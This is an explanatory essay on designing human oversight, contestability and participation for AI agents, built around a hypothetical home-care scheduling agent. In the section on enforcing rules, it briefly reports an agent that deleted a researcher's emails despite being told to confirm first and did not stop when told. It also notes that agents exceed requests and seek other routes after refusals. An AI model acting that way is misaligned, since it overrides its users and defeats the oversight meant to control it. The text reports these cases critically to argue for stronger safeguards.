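People may oversee an agent by interrupting it rather than approving each step, which they can do only if interrupting is easy. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites Anthropic's finding that experienced users approve more actions automatically but also interrupt their agents more often.

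Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, calls this property intervenability. An intervention temporarily changes what an automated system does. Herrmann's example is the emergency brake assistant in trucks, which may brake unnecessarily when a car joins the motorway just ahead. Some drivers switch it off and forget to switch it on again. An intervention button would suspend it for a set time and signal when it was active again.

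An intervention therefore differs from an emergency stop, which shuts the system down, and from a reconfiguration, which changes it permanently. The permission table needs the same distinction. The client may pause messages while she is in hospital, but that shouldn't change the rule for the rest of the year.

Herrmann sorts interventions into six levels by the mental effort they require. The easiest are pausing the system and rejecting a decision. More demanding ones include taking over in detail, temporarily changing a threshold, and trying out a change to see what it does. The hardest have effects that lie in the future or spread to several connected processes. The coordinator may need most of these interventions, while a client with little patience for phones may only ever pause the system.

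Herrmann's main requirements for the interface are:

- People can get the information they need to decide whether and how to intervene.
- Everyone affected can tell when an intervention begins and ends.
- The controls are quick to reach and easy to use.
- People can end an intervention quickly and undo its effects where necessary.
- The system records interventions, ideally with the reasons for them.
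- People can choose between the kinds of intervention that suit the work.
- They can intervene separately in what the system senses, decides or does.

The second requirement changes the home-care design. If the client pauses messages without her daughter knowing, the daughter may take a week of silence as good news. Telling the daughter about the pause slightly reduces the client's privacy but doesn't reveal anything about her pills.

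Recording interventions is more awkward. Records can show that a rule needs changing, for instance if a care worker restores the same visit every Tuesday, but she may stop restoring it if she thinks the coordinator is counting her interventions. Herrmann recognises that many employees will reject an AI system's result only if their organisation backs them, and wants managers to encourage them to do so. The home-care organisation could go further and agree not to use the records to assess staff.

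Herrmann derived the requirements from existing literature, general rules for usable interfaces and analysis of examples, not from empirical studies. The order of the six levels also comes from theory. Herrmann knows of single instances, such as the party button on a heating system, but of no complete intervention interface, and notes that interventions are difficult to test in a laboratory because they respond to exceptional problems. The requirements are sensible questions for a designer, but nobody has shown that meeting them gives people more control.

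### Making a rule hold

Approvals and overrides change how much the agent does without a person. Designers can also change what it is able to do at all. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, treat these as two scales with five levels each. They take the autonomy scale from Feng and colleagues. Their agency scale runs from an agent that only works with text someone gives it to one that can make changes that are costly to undo. They argue that designers should adjust the two together, because an agent that people check less should also be able to do less harm. They describe six ways to do this:

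| Method | What it adjusts | Example in the home-care agent |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | Autonomy | The agent always stops before moving a visit by more than 30 minutes. |
| Escalation | Autonomy | The agent calls the coordinator when it cannot tell whether the client missed a pill. |
| Delegation to another agent | Autonomy | A second agent checks which pharmacy has the medicine, which a person used to do. |
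| Adding or removing tools | Agency | The agent has no tool for changing a dose. |
| Fencing a tool | Agency | The messaging tool rejects the daughter's number until the client has missed two days. |
| Staging changes | Agency | The agent saves a new schedule as a draft, and it takes effect only when someone confirms it. |

A checkpoint and an escalation both bring in a person, but a checkpoint always stops the agent, while an escalation depends on the agent recognising that it needs help. An approval that someone has been promised should therefore be a checkpoint.

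In one of Safin and Balta's two worked examples, a public body uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email them to the responsible unit. In one version of the design, an expert approved each item before the agent emailed it. As the system became more accurate, the designers dropped this checkpoint and sent only the uncertain items to an expert. Somebody had to decide how many misdirected documents were acceptable, and the people who sent those documents might have chosen a lower number. Safin and Balta do note that stakeholders may weigh accuracy, speed and other qualities differently.

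Safin and Balta consider reversibility a property of the action, regardless of who approves it. In the document system, they classed the emails as reversible and relied on the recipients to correct mistakes. An email to the daughter would need a different classification, because she cannot forget what she has read. Whether an action is reversible therefore depends on the setting as well as the software, and the client should help classify it. Safin and Balta present their scales as qualitative aids and leave open how well the methods work beyond their two cases.

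The methods also differ in how reliably they enforce a rule. Restricting tools and permissions is the most dependable, since a restricted messaging tool will reject the daughter's number whatever the model attempts. However, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes isolating an agent's tools as safe but high-maintenance, because someone has to configure each new capability. Restrictions can also leave gaps. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents may do more than people asked while staying within their permissions, and they look for other routes after a refusal. A home-care agent that couldn't message the daughter might put a note in the family's shared calendar, so the programmers would have to restrict the calendar too.

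A restriction on a whole category of tools is only as reliable as the sorting of tools into that category. Yan built a program in which a language model sorted tools by their consequences. Its main label matched people's for 90% of 100 unseen tools, which were chosen to include difficult ones. If the model confidently mislabelled a messaging tool, a rule to ask before sending anything would fail for that tool.

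Well-built software will wait for a person to press the approval button, but it cannot make them read the request first.

Written instructions to the model are the least dependable method, because models do not always follow them. Yan recounts how a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting her emails and did not stop when she told it to. Tool restrictions cannot ensure that a reminder is tactful, or that it doesn't put pressure on the client by mentioning her daughter's worry, but an instruction can make a tactless or pressuring reminder less likely. The organisation should write instructions for such matters of judgement, and restrict the tools wherever it has promised somebody that something will never happen.

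A buyer also needs to know whether the agent stops where the supplier promises. Feng and colleagues propose autonomy certificates for this purpose, which would cap the level at which an agent may run. The developer would give an independent body a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", which is evidence that the agent behaves at a certain level and no higher. The body, which could be a government agency, a non-profit organisation or a company, would run its own tests before issuing the certificate. After a minor change, the developer might need only a quick review to renew the certificate.

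Such a certificate would spare a small organisation tests that it cannot afford. But a single maximum level would be of little use for the home-care agent, which runs at level 5 for short moves and level 4 for long ones. The certificate would have to permit level 5, so it would not assure the client that the agent waits for her consent before long moves. A certificate for each kind of action would be more informative, but it could not show that approvers are attentive. Feng and colleagues themselves point out that an agent that needs only a simple approval to complete a risky task poses similar risks to one that needs none.

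### Tests that participants write

Software developers use acceptance tests to check whether a program does what the customer ordered. Each test describes a situation and the result the customer expects. The people who negotiated the home-care agent's rules can write such tests without knowing how to program, and they can draw most of the situations from their recorded expectations.

| Situation | What the agent should do | Who asked for the test |
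|---|---|---|
| The client skips Sunday's pill and takes Monday's | Remind her on Sunday and contact nobody else | Client |
| She misses the pills on Sunday and Monday | Send her daughter one message, with a copy to her | Daughter |
| She is in hospital for three days and her dispenser stays closed | Contact nobody | Care worker |
| She has missed one day, and her daughter asks the agent whether she is taking her pills | Suggest that the daughter ask her mother, without hinting at the answer | Client |

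Writing the tests can expose gaps in the permission table. The agent will fail the third test unless somebody tells it that the client is in hospital, so the programmers need to let the care worker enter this. Otherwise, the client will have to remember to pause the messages before she leaves for hospital. The fourth test covers a use that the designers may not have intended. Van de Poel recommends such tests because a design may support a value only as long as people use it as planned.

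If a language model produces the response, the programmers should run each test many times, because the model may answer differently each time. An agent that gives the secret away in 10% of conversations would still pass all 20 of 20 independent runs about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12). For the fourth test, it would be safer to deny the agent access to the pill record whenever it talks to the daughter.

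An agent can pass every test and still leave the client with less say over her life. Umbrello and van de Poel mention a warning from Dutch scientists that a contact-tracing app could give people a false sense of security and lead them to keep less distance from each other. Similarly, the client's daughter might phone less often because the agent hasn't sent her anything, or phone every evening to ask about the pills. Testing the software alone wouldn't reveal either change. Umbrello and van de Poel therefore recommend trying a system with a few people first and increasing the number in steps, as researchers do with new drugs. The organisation could begin with one care worker's round.

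Participants should also check the earlier translations, because a test can accurately check a requirement that was wrong from the start. Cociancig and Heuer call the translation of values into requirements a major blind spot, and advise researchers to check it with mock-ups and feedback or by comparing it with existing systems. A facilitator could show the client a printed copy of the message her daughter would receive. The client may have agreed to "a message after two missed days" and still be appalled to read "Your mother is not complying with her medication".

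Some meaning gets lost at every step, just as it does when a care worker's remark becomes "dose missed" in the agent's data. The number 2 may be all that remains of the client's reasons in the program. A new programmer could easily change it to 1, thinking an earlier warning must be safer. The agent would then fail the client's first test. If she has allowed the organisation to keep her reason beside that test, the programmer will find out about the dizziness before her daughter gets a message.

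## Revising the agreement in use and judging the process

Suppose the home-care agent passes all the participants' tests for a year. During that year, the supplier replaces the agent's language model, and the daughter moves to a flat ten minutes from her mother. The agent still waits for two missed days before it sends her a message. But that rule was a compromise made with the daughter when she lived too far away to notice a problem herself, and she can now drop in.

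### Why an agreement ages

An update can change what the agent does even if nobody edits the permission table. The programmers used the pill dispenser to define a missed day. If a new model can also infer from a care worker's notes that the client hasn't been taking her pills, it might mention this when the daughter asks about something else. Because AI systems change quickly, Elmqvist and colleagues conclude that participation has to be continuous and that people should demand oversight of significant changes, especially in critical domains.

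People's skills and habits change too. When the coordinator agreed that the agent could move visits by up to 30 minutes, she knew from years of telephoning clients who could wait for breakfast. After a year without those calls she may have forgotten, and her successor will never have learned it. Either of them can still move a visit back to its original time, but they will be worse at noticing when they should.

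Values can also change after people adopt a system. In *Design for value change* (2018), van de Poel pointed out that the literature on value sensitive design had largely neglected such changes, and he proposed a taxonomy of them and some technical features for dealing with them. TU Delft's *How to incorporate changing values in new technology?* gives the example of social media, where fake news and political polarization led platforms to consider truth and the prevention of harm when deciding which messages to allow. In his white paper with colleagues, van de Poel adds that the social consequences of a new technology often become clear only in use, so he recommends monitoring it and, if the consequences are bad, redesigning it or taking other measures.

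What people expect to decide for themselves may shift in the same way. At first the client expected to settle her breakfast time with the care worker. After a year of messages, she may no longer expect to discuss it. Perhaps she has found that the time matters less to her than she thought, or perhaps she refused three changes, got her breakfast late anyway, and stopped minding, which would be an adaptive preference. She might say the same thing in both cases, so the organisation has to find out whether she had a real chance to keep the old arrangement.

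### When to reopen a rule

Continuous participation would soon exhaust a client who mainly wants her breakfast. It is more practical to agree in advance on the events that reopen a rule:

| Event | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| New capability | The supplier adds a feature that listens for falls. | The feature stays off until clients have decided whether they want it. |
| New use | Managers want to compare care workers by their visit records. | The care workers decide with the managers whether to allow it. |
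| Change in overrides | Care workers restore far more visits than usual. | Care workers and the coordinator look at the restored visits together. |
| Repeated complaints | Several clients complain about the same message. | The clients rewrite it with a facilitator. |
| New group affected | The organisation takes on clients with dementia. | They or people who know them well join the process before the agent contacts them. |
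| New circumstances | The daughter moves nearby. | She and her mother reconsider the messages. |

New uses are easy to overlook because the equipment stays the same. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the police in Rotterdam used scan cars, which carry cameras, to check whether people were keeping 1.5 metres apart. In December 2022 they received a reprimand for violating privacy law, according to TU Delft's *Contestable AI gives citizens more control over smart technology*.

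The number of overrides varies by chance, so the organisation needs a threshold for investigating a change. Suppose care workers restore ten visits in an average month, independently of one another. Even if nothing has changed, they will restore 17 or more in about 3% of months (assuming a Poisson distribution), so 17 is a reasonable trigger. They will restore three or fewer in only about 1% of months, and the organisation should investigate that too, because the agent may have improved or the care workers may have given up correcting it.

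Participants should also be able to ask for a review without any such event, but one request per person for each rule every six months would probably be enough. If the daughter could reopen the question of immediate alerts every week, the client could not rely on the agreement. The client's right to stop messages about her pills should not depend on a review.

### Contestable AI

A client whose breakfast is late today needs a way to dispute the decision that delayed it, because a review of the rules does not help her. The organisation also needs to learn from her dispute. Designers call a system's openness to dispute its contestability. *Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) describes contestable AI systems as open and responsive to human intervention throughout their lifecycle, including design and development.

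They draw on earlier work arguing that a "human in the loop" is not enough for this. The person affected must be able to exchange arguments about her case with someone who controls the system, so she needs a justification as well as an explanation. The agent can explain that it moved a client's visit because a care worker was ill and the client's visit was the shortest on the round. But if the client asks why people with short visits should be the ones to wait, somebody has to justify the rule.

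The framework has five system features. The table follows the poster version of *Contestable AI by Design* in showing who uses them:

| Feature | Who uses it | Example in home care |
|---|---|---|
| Built-in safeguards | Developers, to constrain both the AI system and the staff who control it | A second program checks every moved visit and refers disagreements to a person. |
| Interactive control | Staff and the people affected | The care worker restores a visit, or the client adds that her sister telephones at nine. |
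| Explanations | The people affected | The message gives the reason for the new time. |
| Requests for human review | The people affected, and third parties on their behalf | The client or a patients' association asks the coordinator to reconsider. |
| Tools for scrutiny | The people affected and third parties | The association checks whether the agent moves some clients' visits more often than others'. |

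The framework also lists six development practices. Developers put safeguards in place before they start, and they let stakeholders dispute the choice of data and models. They assure quality during development and after deployment, plan how to reduce risks, and accept oversight by third parties.

Alfrink and colleagues based the framework, which they called preliminary, on a systematic review of mostly theoretical papers published between 2016 and 2021. Two years later, in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024) wrote that practitioners had evaluated little of the knowledge about contestable AI. The features are plausible, but their presence in a system does not show that anyone has used them successfully.

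### The camera-car study

In *Contestable Camera Cars*, Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2023) asked officials what obstacles such a system would face. Amsterdam already uses camera cars to check whether drivers have paid for parking. Software reads the number plates, and an inspector reviews four photographs before the city issues a fine. Drivers can view the photographs online and appeal within six weeks.

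The researchers made a video of just under two minutes about an imagined car that looks for rubbish in the streets. In the video, some people feel watched and avoid public places, the system mistakes other objects for rubbish, and its model becomes outdated, so rubbish piles up. Residents get an explanation, contact the city and discuss their concern with a representative. Together they decide what to do. The city then displays the car's purpose on the side of the car, discards personal data before transmission, has a person check the images, and updates the model regularly.

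Between May and September 2022, the researchers showed the video to 17 Amsterdam civil servants who worked with AI, and interviewed each of them, usually for 30 to 45 minutes. They grouped the answers into 13 challenges under three themes: civic participation, democratic control and the city's capacity.

Several civil servants worried about "reporting inequality". Residents of affluent neighbourhoods report more stray rubbish, so they get better service than the city considers fair. A car that finds rubbish by itself could correct this, but if residents can contest what the car does, those who complain most may regain their advantage. Some civil servants were therefore wary of changing a system in response to individual reports. Others thought it acceptable if the change helped most citizens.

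The same could happen in home care. Suppose clients with family nearby and clients who live alone each suffer, as a group, 20 harmful visit changes a month. Families report half of the changes affecting the first group, and clients who live alone report a tenth of theirs, so the organisation receives ten complaints from the first group and two from the second. If it fixes whatever people complain about, clients with family nearby get ten of the twelve fixes. The coordinator can reduce the imbalance by telephoning, each month, a few clients chosen at random from those who have not complained.

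The civil servants thought the elected municipal council should debate whether and how the city uses AI. But they pointed out that the politicians who commission a system often know too little to debate it, and that the people who build it are not accountable to citizens. Agreements also go out of date when a newly elected government changes the city's policy, because nobody routinely updates the software that carries out the old one.

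At least one civil servant felt that an advisory council had not fully understood a proposal to use AI on benefit applications. The council was probably the Participation Council, which had advised against Smart Check. Its members may well have misunderstood parts of the design, but they did not need to understand every part to judge whether the system was proportionate.

The third theme explains why a justified complaint may change nothing. Staff could report flaws to the developers through the city's service management system, but citizens could not. Contracts with outside suppliers typically ran for three years, and the city sometimes had to wait for the next tender to add requirements, for example on transparency. One civil servant compared contestability to freedom of information requests, which staff were two years behind in handling. Before it signs a contract, the home-care organisation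 should therefore negotiate the right to change the agent's rules, and it should set aside staff time for complaints.

### Five loops

From the interviews, Alfrink and colleagues constructed a model of how disputes could affect a public AI system. Citizens elect a council, developers turn its policy into software, and the software helps make decisions about citizens. Five loops lead back from the citizens:

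| Loop | What it does | Example in home care |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Lets a person dispute a single decision | The client asks for her old breakfast time. |
| 2 | Lets people take part in development | Clients and care workers write tests for an update. |
| 3 | Lets people take part in making policy | Clients help decide whether the organisation should monitor pills at all. |
| 4 | Takes the pattern of disputes to developers | After 30 disputes about late breakfasts, the programmers lower the 30-minute limit. |
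| 5 | Takes the pattern of disputes to policy-makers | After the same disputes, the managers hire another care worker for the mornings. |

The last two loops matter because people who dispute a decision usually know only their own case. One client can't tell whether her late breakfast was bad luck or a fault in the schedule, but 30 complaints together may show that there are too few care workers. Alfrink and colleagues found that the city had concentrated on the first two loops. They suggest that a fully contestable public system needs all five.

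The interviews show which obstacles officials expect, but not whether the loops work. Ten of the 17 civil servants worked in innovation and research, mostly on pilot projects, and all 17 were responding to a short video they had just seen for the first time. No residents took part. The model also assumes an elected council, which can lose the next election if it ignores complaints. Home-care clients cannot vote out the managers, so the third and fifth loops would depend on what the mandate lets clients decide.

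### Why people may not appeal

To dispute a decision, people have to know that they can. The EU's data protection regulation gives people a right to human intervention in decisions that are made solely by automated means and have legal or similarly significant effects on them. In April 2025, the research firm Invior surveyed 1,480 Dutch residents about data protection rights for the Dutch data protection authority, which published the results in April 2026. According to the trade news site PPC Land (2026), 37% did not know that the right to human intervention existed, whereas 89% knew that they could ask what an organisation does with their data.

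Thirty-seven percent, possibly including some of the same people, believed in a right that the researchers had made up, the right "not to be treated by a computer". Even in the group with the strongest digital skills, 40% wrongly thought they had no right to human oversight.

People may also fail to suspect that an algorithm is involved. The researchers described someone who had waited a long time for social housing but, unlike others in the same position, was never invited to a viewing. Only 36% of respondents thought an algorithm was a probable cause. The scenario came from the real case of a man called Jason. He could not have appealed until he requested his data and discovered that software had excluded him because of an error in calculating his income.

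The survey also asked whether an organisation had ever made an adverse decision about respondents without being able to explain it. Of the 19% who said yes, 44% had complained to the organisation and 5% had contacted the authority, while 39% had not complained at all. Those who had not complained gave these reasons, among others:

| Reason | Share |
|---|---|
| Did not know they could complain | 31% |
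| Did not know where or how | 27% |
| Did not consider it serious enough | 20% |
| Saw no point | 18% |

These percentages are rough, since only about 110 people had not complained, and the question did not establish that the decisions were automated. Only 15% of invited panel members completed the survey. They may have been more interested in the subject than other people, in which case awareness in the whole population is probably lower.

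A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that people accept a system's decisions. The home-care organisation could make appeals easier by putting a name and telephone number in every message about a moved visit, and by letting care workers pass on complaints they hear during visits. It should not rely on the legal right, which may not cover a late breakfast and does not apply if a person makes the decision.

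### How to judge a process

The organisation also has to judge whether the participatory process was worthwhile, since even friendly, well-attended meetings may have had no effect on the agent. The organisation can check this by picking a requirement and asking who wanted it. Civil servants in the camera-car study described efforts to make each requirement traceable to the person who set it, for instance by keeping emails that record design decisions.

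The design team should also start from each participant's requests and find out what happened to them. Otherwise it will find only the requests it granted, and some of those may be for things it would have done anyway. If the team writes down its planned design before the first meeting, it will be easier to tell later what participants changed.

The importance of changes matters more than their number. Ten new icons do not make up for a pill monitor that clients never had a chance to refuse. The organisation should check whether participants ever stopped a feature or changed who decides something. If they never did, the designers may have proposed only good features. But if nobody can describe an objection that would have stopped a feature, participants probably never had the power to stop one.

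Once the agent is in use, the organisation can count how often people override it, refuse its proposals and appeal, and how often each of these succeeds. Suppose the agent proposes 40 long changes to visit times a month and clients refuse eight of them. Refusing is useful if six of those clients then get a time they accept, but their consent is a formality if seven get the new time anyway because nobody else can come.

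Psychologists also measure autonomy with questionnaires, including some based on self-determination theory. The organisation could use a validated questionnaire, meaning one that researchers have tested to see whether it measures what it is supposed to, before it introduces the agent and again six months later. Small groups give unreliable results, however. Suppose individual changes on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 0.8. With 12 clients, the standard error of the average change is 0.8/√12 ≈ 0.23, so an improvement of 0.3 could easily be chance. With 100 clients, the standard error is 0.08, and the same improvement would be hard to explain by chance. It could still have another cause, such as a popular new care worker. The questionnaire measures how autonomous people feel, so the organisation should also compare the scores with what happens when people refuse.

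### Why satisfaction is weak evidence

Satisfaction is easy to measure but hard to interpret, because a client who has stopped expecting a say in her visiting times may be satisfied with the agent. Her satisfaction could come from an adaptive preference that the agent may have helped to cause. The white paper by van de Poel and colleagues describes a Delft workshop on measuring manipulation. Researchers there discussed a simulation of a book recommender whose hidden influence could lead users to adapt their preferences in ways that departed from their original intentions.

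Designers can also produce consent more directly. In the same white paper, Muñoz Sanz argues that workplace interfaces, platforms and sensors win consent through play, personalization and the promise of autonomy, though they may increase workloads. He draws on the philosopher Byung-Chul Han, who thinks smart technologies control people by gratifying rather than disciplining them. An app that gave care workers a badge for finishing their rounds early might be popular, even if it led them to skip their breaks.

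This does not mean that satisfied people are usually deceived. A care worker may enjoy the badge and know exactly what it is for, and telling her that her satisfaction isn't real would be disrespectful. Her satisfaction is better evidence if it lasts when conditions change. The organisation could turn the badges off for a month and then ask the care workers whether they want them back. It could also ask whether they regret any of the rounds they rushed. The Delft workshop considered regret and a gap between stated and actual preferences as possible signs of manipulation, but left open how reliable they are.

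### The STAR-C health coach

Few of these measures are available for a system that is still in development, such as STAR-C, a digital coach from northern Sweden. *Responsible design of an AI system for health behavior change* (Lindgren, Lindvall and Richter-Sundberg, 2025) describes the design of the coach, which is meant to help people prevent cardiovascular disease between health checks held every ten years. Nine experts in fields such as medicine, psychology and nutrition took part in the first phase, and the researchers interviewed five other people. In the second phase, they invited 40 people who had attended a health check to help design the coach. Six accepted, of whom four came to three sessions and two came to one.

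Lindgren and colleagues published a table that connects social norms with values and with the coach's goals. Two of its eleven rows show how this works for autonomy:

| Norm | Values | The coach's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Each individual decides about their own behaviour and is responsible for it | Autonomy, self-determination | Help people set goals that suit their readiness for change |
| Humans are in control of technology | Autonomy, self-determination, competence, privacy | Be transparent and explain itself, and give people ways to control it |

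The most interesting disagreement was about weight loss. The experts wanted to leave it out because of the stigma around weight and because they doubted an app could do much about obesity. But the potential users cited it as a main reason to change how they ate and exercised. As a compromise, users can add weight loss as a motivation of their own and follow their progress, but the coach does not offer it as a goal or give tailored advice on it.

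The users therefore changed the design in a way a reader can trace, but they did not get the feature they asked for. The experts had reason to be cautious, because people with overweight in another study had avoided a similar app that reinforced their negative self-image. Still, the compromise leaves the users without the coach's advice on one of their main goals. The table of norms has no row for weight, so anyone who relied on it alone would miss the disagreement.

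The process described in the paper ended with a prototype. Lindgren and colleagues did not measure whether people who use the coach govern their own lives better, and they acknowledge that the study's main limitation is its small number of participants. The table will also need revision because, as the experts noted, drinking on weekdays is becoming more acceptable and ideas of risky drinking are changing.

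### The Aarhus cases

Elmqvist and colleagues, most of them at Aarhus University, describe five projects that had some element of participation:

| Project | What people influenced | What limited their influence or the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Language teaching in Danish high schools | Teachers helped design tools, and students labelled texts that trained the models. | The community of teachers has not yet grown beyond the pilot school. |
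| Creative work | Designers trying out a prototype used AI ideas early on and set them aside later. | The project mainly diagnosed problems, and nobody measured long-term effects. |
| Wikipedia | Editors and researchers chose a tool that highlights sentences but edits nothing. | Only five editors tested it, all of whom had been involved in AI development for Wikipedia. |
| Weather forecasts for farmers | The company redesigned its maps after farmers found them unfamiliar. | The company owns the weather stations and their data. |
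| Quality control at LEGO | Workers rejected augmented-reality glasses, and the designers built a display into the table. | The researchers alone chose the AI methods, and nobody followed up over time. |

The cases show that participants can change a design in ways that matter to them. The clearest example is the LEGO workers, who refused one technology and got another. The farmers' case shows that a technically better product can be worse for its users. The company's forecast maps showed uncertainty and were more accurate than the sharp radar images farmers knew, but farmers tended to read the difference as a sign of lower quality. The new maps are a compromise between the two styles.

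Elmqvist and colleagues go further and conclude that participation produces better outcomes and that involving people early saves money later. Their cases can't establish this, because they chose them from their own research to illustrate a framework they had already developed, and they describe the cases as analytical rather than empirical. They considered making "measuring success" one of the framework's principles, but dropped it because it is an outcome of participation rather than a commitment. That is a reasonable way to define participation, but it leaves the framework without a test of whether participation worked.

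STAR-C and the Aarhus projects also lack a comparison with a similar system designed without participation. The LEGO designers might also have abandoned the glasses after an ordinary usability test. A home-care organisation with 20 rounds could make a fairer comparison by randomly choosing ten on which clients and care workers would negotiate the agent's rules. On the other ten, experts would set the rules after interviewing the same kinds of people. After six months, the organisation could compare successful refusals, serious errors, scores on an autonomy scale and hours of work.

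If the experts' rules did just as well, the case for negotiation would rest on the clients' right to a say, which no such trial can refute.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| Nobody can name a request that the organisation refused. | The records contain only successes. |
| Participants' contributions all concern wording and layout. | People joined too late, or the mandate was too narrow. |
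| Overrides have almost stopped. | The agent has improved, or people have given up. |
| Most complaints come from the same few families. | Other clients may have the same problems but not report them. |
| Clients refuse changes but get the new time anyway. | Consent is a formality. |
| People are satisfied but cannot say what they could refuse. | They may have adapted to having no choice. |
| The supplier has updated the agent, but nobody has reviewed the rules. | The agreement may no longer describe what the agent does. |

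## One AI system used in many settings

When the supplier updates the home-care agent, every organisation that bought it gets the new version. The client and her daughter worked out their rule about missed pills with people who knew them both. The same software may serve 5,000 other organisations, and it probably runs on a general-purpose model that another company trained for customers in all kinds of work. People can only negotiate such rules in one setting at a time, but developers who have never visited any of these settings have already decided much of what the agent does.

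Negotiating every rule separately in every organisation would take a very long time. Suppose the agent needs 30 rules and ten people spend an hour on each. The 5,000 organisations would spend 1.5 million hours, much of it on the same questions, such as whether clients get copies of messages about them. If the organisations settled 24 of the rules jointly, the other six would take 300,000 hours. But if nobody else writes the joint rules, the supplier will.

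### Participation in layers

Foundation models are large models that companies train on vast general datasets and developers then adapt to particular tasks. In *Participation in the Age of Foundation Models*, Suresh, Tseng and colleagues (2024) reviewed how the makers of these models had sought outside input. They classified these efforts using Delgado and colleagues' four modes of participation, which range from consulting people to letting them own the process.

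| Form of input | What people do | Mode |
|---|---|---|
| Feedback on answers | Paid raters choose the better of two answers, and developers train the model on their choices. | Consult |
| Public rules | People vote on principles for the model or discuss them. | Include, but only consult in how much is at stake |
| Red teaming | Outside experts try to make the model fail. | Between consult and include |
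| Work within one field | People in a field such as maternal health draft guidelines or tests. | Mostly include |

Suresh and colleagues conclude that there is a "participatory ceiling", a limit on how far affected communities can shape a model meant for almost every purpose. People who voted on rules, for example, had little say in whether a company built the model, what other data it used or where others could use it.

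They give two reasons for the ceiling. First, companies have little incentive to share control, since they exist mainly to serve their shareholders and often stress that they are not liable for what individual users do with their products. Second, people contribute most when they know the setting, and a universal model has no particular setting. A high-school teacher can say a lot about the risks of a tutoring tool in her own classroom, but she has much less to go on if asked whether it is more important for a language model to be respectful or to convey clear intentions.

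Changing the owner would help only with the incentives, because a government or an open-source community that trained a universal model would still work at a distance from the places where people use it. The review doesn't prove that nobody could do better, since the researchers chose its examples by judgement and found a few projects that pushed against the limit on participation. One of these, UbuntuAI, proposes that African artists jointly build a dataset of their work and license it for payment.

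Suresh and colleagues suggest adding two layers above the foundation. The "subfloor" contains shared data, tools, norms and governance for one field, and the "surface" is a single use of the model in a particular place. In one of their hypothetical cases, clinics want software that transcribes conversations between doctors and patients. Patient organisations pool recordings of different accents and dialects, because a single clinic would have too few recordings of the rarer dialects. They also list the risks that auditors should check. Each clinic uses this shared material, and its own patients and staff decide whether they want the software at all.

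Associations of clients, a care workers' union and the home-care organisations could run a subfloor for home care, which might keep a common set of acceptance tests. The test that a client's pill dispenser stays closed while she is in hospital would be useful almost everywhere. The test about skipping Sunday's pill might interest other organisations too, although the dizziness before church concerns only one client.

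A subfloor can also put pressure on the company that makes the model. In another hypothetical case, a media union gathers the copyright claims of many writers and publishers, who have too little leverage individually, and negotiates a licence with model developers. Home-care organisations could likewise refuse an update together, which none of them could realistically do alone.

The proposal has weaknesses, several of which Suresh and colleagues acknowledge. If the agent reveals a client's secret, the model's developer, the subfloor and the home-care organisation can all blame one another. A subfloor with a very large remit, such as the whole English language, would bring back the centralisation it was meant to reduce. Meetings also take time, often from people who have little of it. The three case studies drew on discussions with experts in each field, but nobody has tried them out.

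### Writing public principles into a model

Collective Constitutional AI was an early attempt to involve the public in shaping the underlying model itself. Anthropic ran it in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that collects public input on AI. A "constitution" here is a list of principles used to train a model, such as an instruction to choose the most respectful response. A representative sample of about 1,000 American adults voted on candidate principles and could submit their own. Anthropic kept the principles with high agreement and used them to train a model by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores given to its answers.

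The selection removed the more controversial principles. Suresh and colleagues give the example of whether the model should put the individual or the collective good first. That question matters a lot for autonomy, because some families think an old woman should decide about her own care and others think the whole family should. A constitution made of points most people agree on therefore gives the home-care organisation no guidance on some of its hardest disputes. It may still be a sensible basis for a floor, which ought to contain rules that people in very different settings can accept.

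Participants also had no guarantee that their votes would change the model's behaviour, because principles influence its answers through a complicated training process. Suresh and colleagues consider the effect of such input neither guaranteed nor transparent.

### The forum on proactive agents

Deliberative polls give people more time to think than a vote on a list of principles does. According to *DeliberationBench* (2026), they are meant to show what a representative group would think if it had the time and resources to consider an issue more deeply. Participants' opinions often change substantially during the process, and polarised groups may move closer together on complex policy questions.

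Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab, directed by the political scientist James Fishkin, has run several such polls with Meta. A 2023 forum on chatbots showed why time to think can matter. About 60% of the participants had used ChatGPT, and those who hadn't were generally more cautious (Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab, 2024). After deliberating, the two groups had usually moved towards each other's views.

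At the next forum, in October 2024, participants discussed how proactive and personalised AI agents should be and how they should interact with users. Nearly 900 people took part in India, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (2025). The lab recruited each national sample independently and therefore treats the event as five separate deliberations. A control group of 1,033 people answered both surveys without deliberating. If approval of a proposal rose by ten points among participants and three among controls, the forum would account for roughly seven of the ten points.

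Participants read background material with costs and benefits, discussed 19 proposals in small groups and put questions to experts. The main shifts were mostly in favour of AI, according to CDDRL's *Deliberative Democracy and the Ethical Challenges of Generative AI*, a brief from the Stanford centre to which the lab belongs:

- Fewer people agreed that more proactive agents are intrusive.
- Fewer agreed that people will feel less lonely with AI.
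- More agreed that agents save companies time and resources and help people become more creative.
- In several countries, people saw considerably more benefit in AI than before.
- More people used AI tools. In Turkey, the share rose from nearly 70% to 84%.

Most of these shifts are convenient for a company that makes AI agents. Participants may have become more favourable because they understood agents better, and they did improve on some factual questions, although technical ones remained hard. They may also have responded to a flattering presentation. Comparison with the control group cannot separate these explanations, because its members received neither the briefing nor the discussion.

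Even so, participants preferred to choose actively what an agent remembers about them, rather than accept a default or be asked only once. They wanted agents to ask clarifying questions first and to be open about the tasks they complete. They also found it more acceptable for an agent to help with a user's relationships if the other person knew about it. This last preference is unusual in this research because it protects someone other than the user.

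Summaries of the forum differ in emphasis. The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Meta and Stanford’s Deliberative Democracy Lab Release Results from Second Community Forum* lists support for human-like agents that respond to emotional cues. CDDRL highlights that people wanted to be told when an agent was detecting these cues. A product team that read only the first summary could build such an agent without including that notification.

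### The Industry-Wide Forum and Global Dialogues

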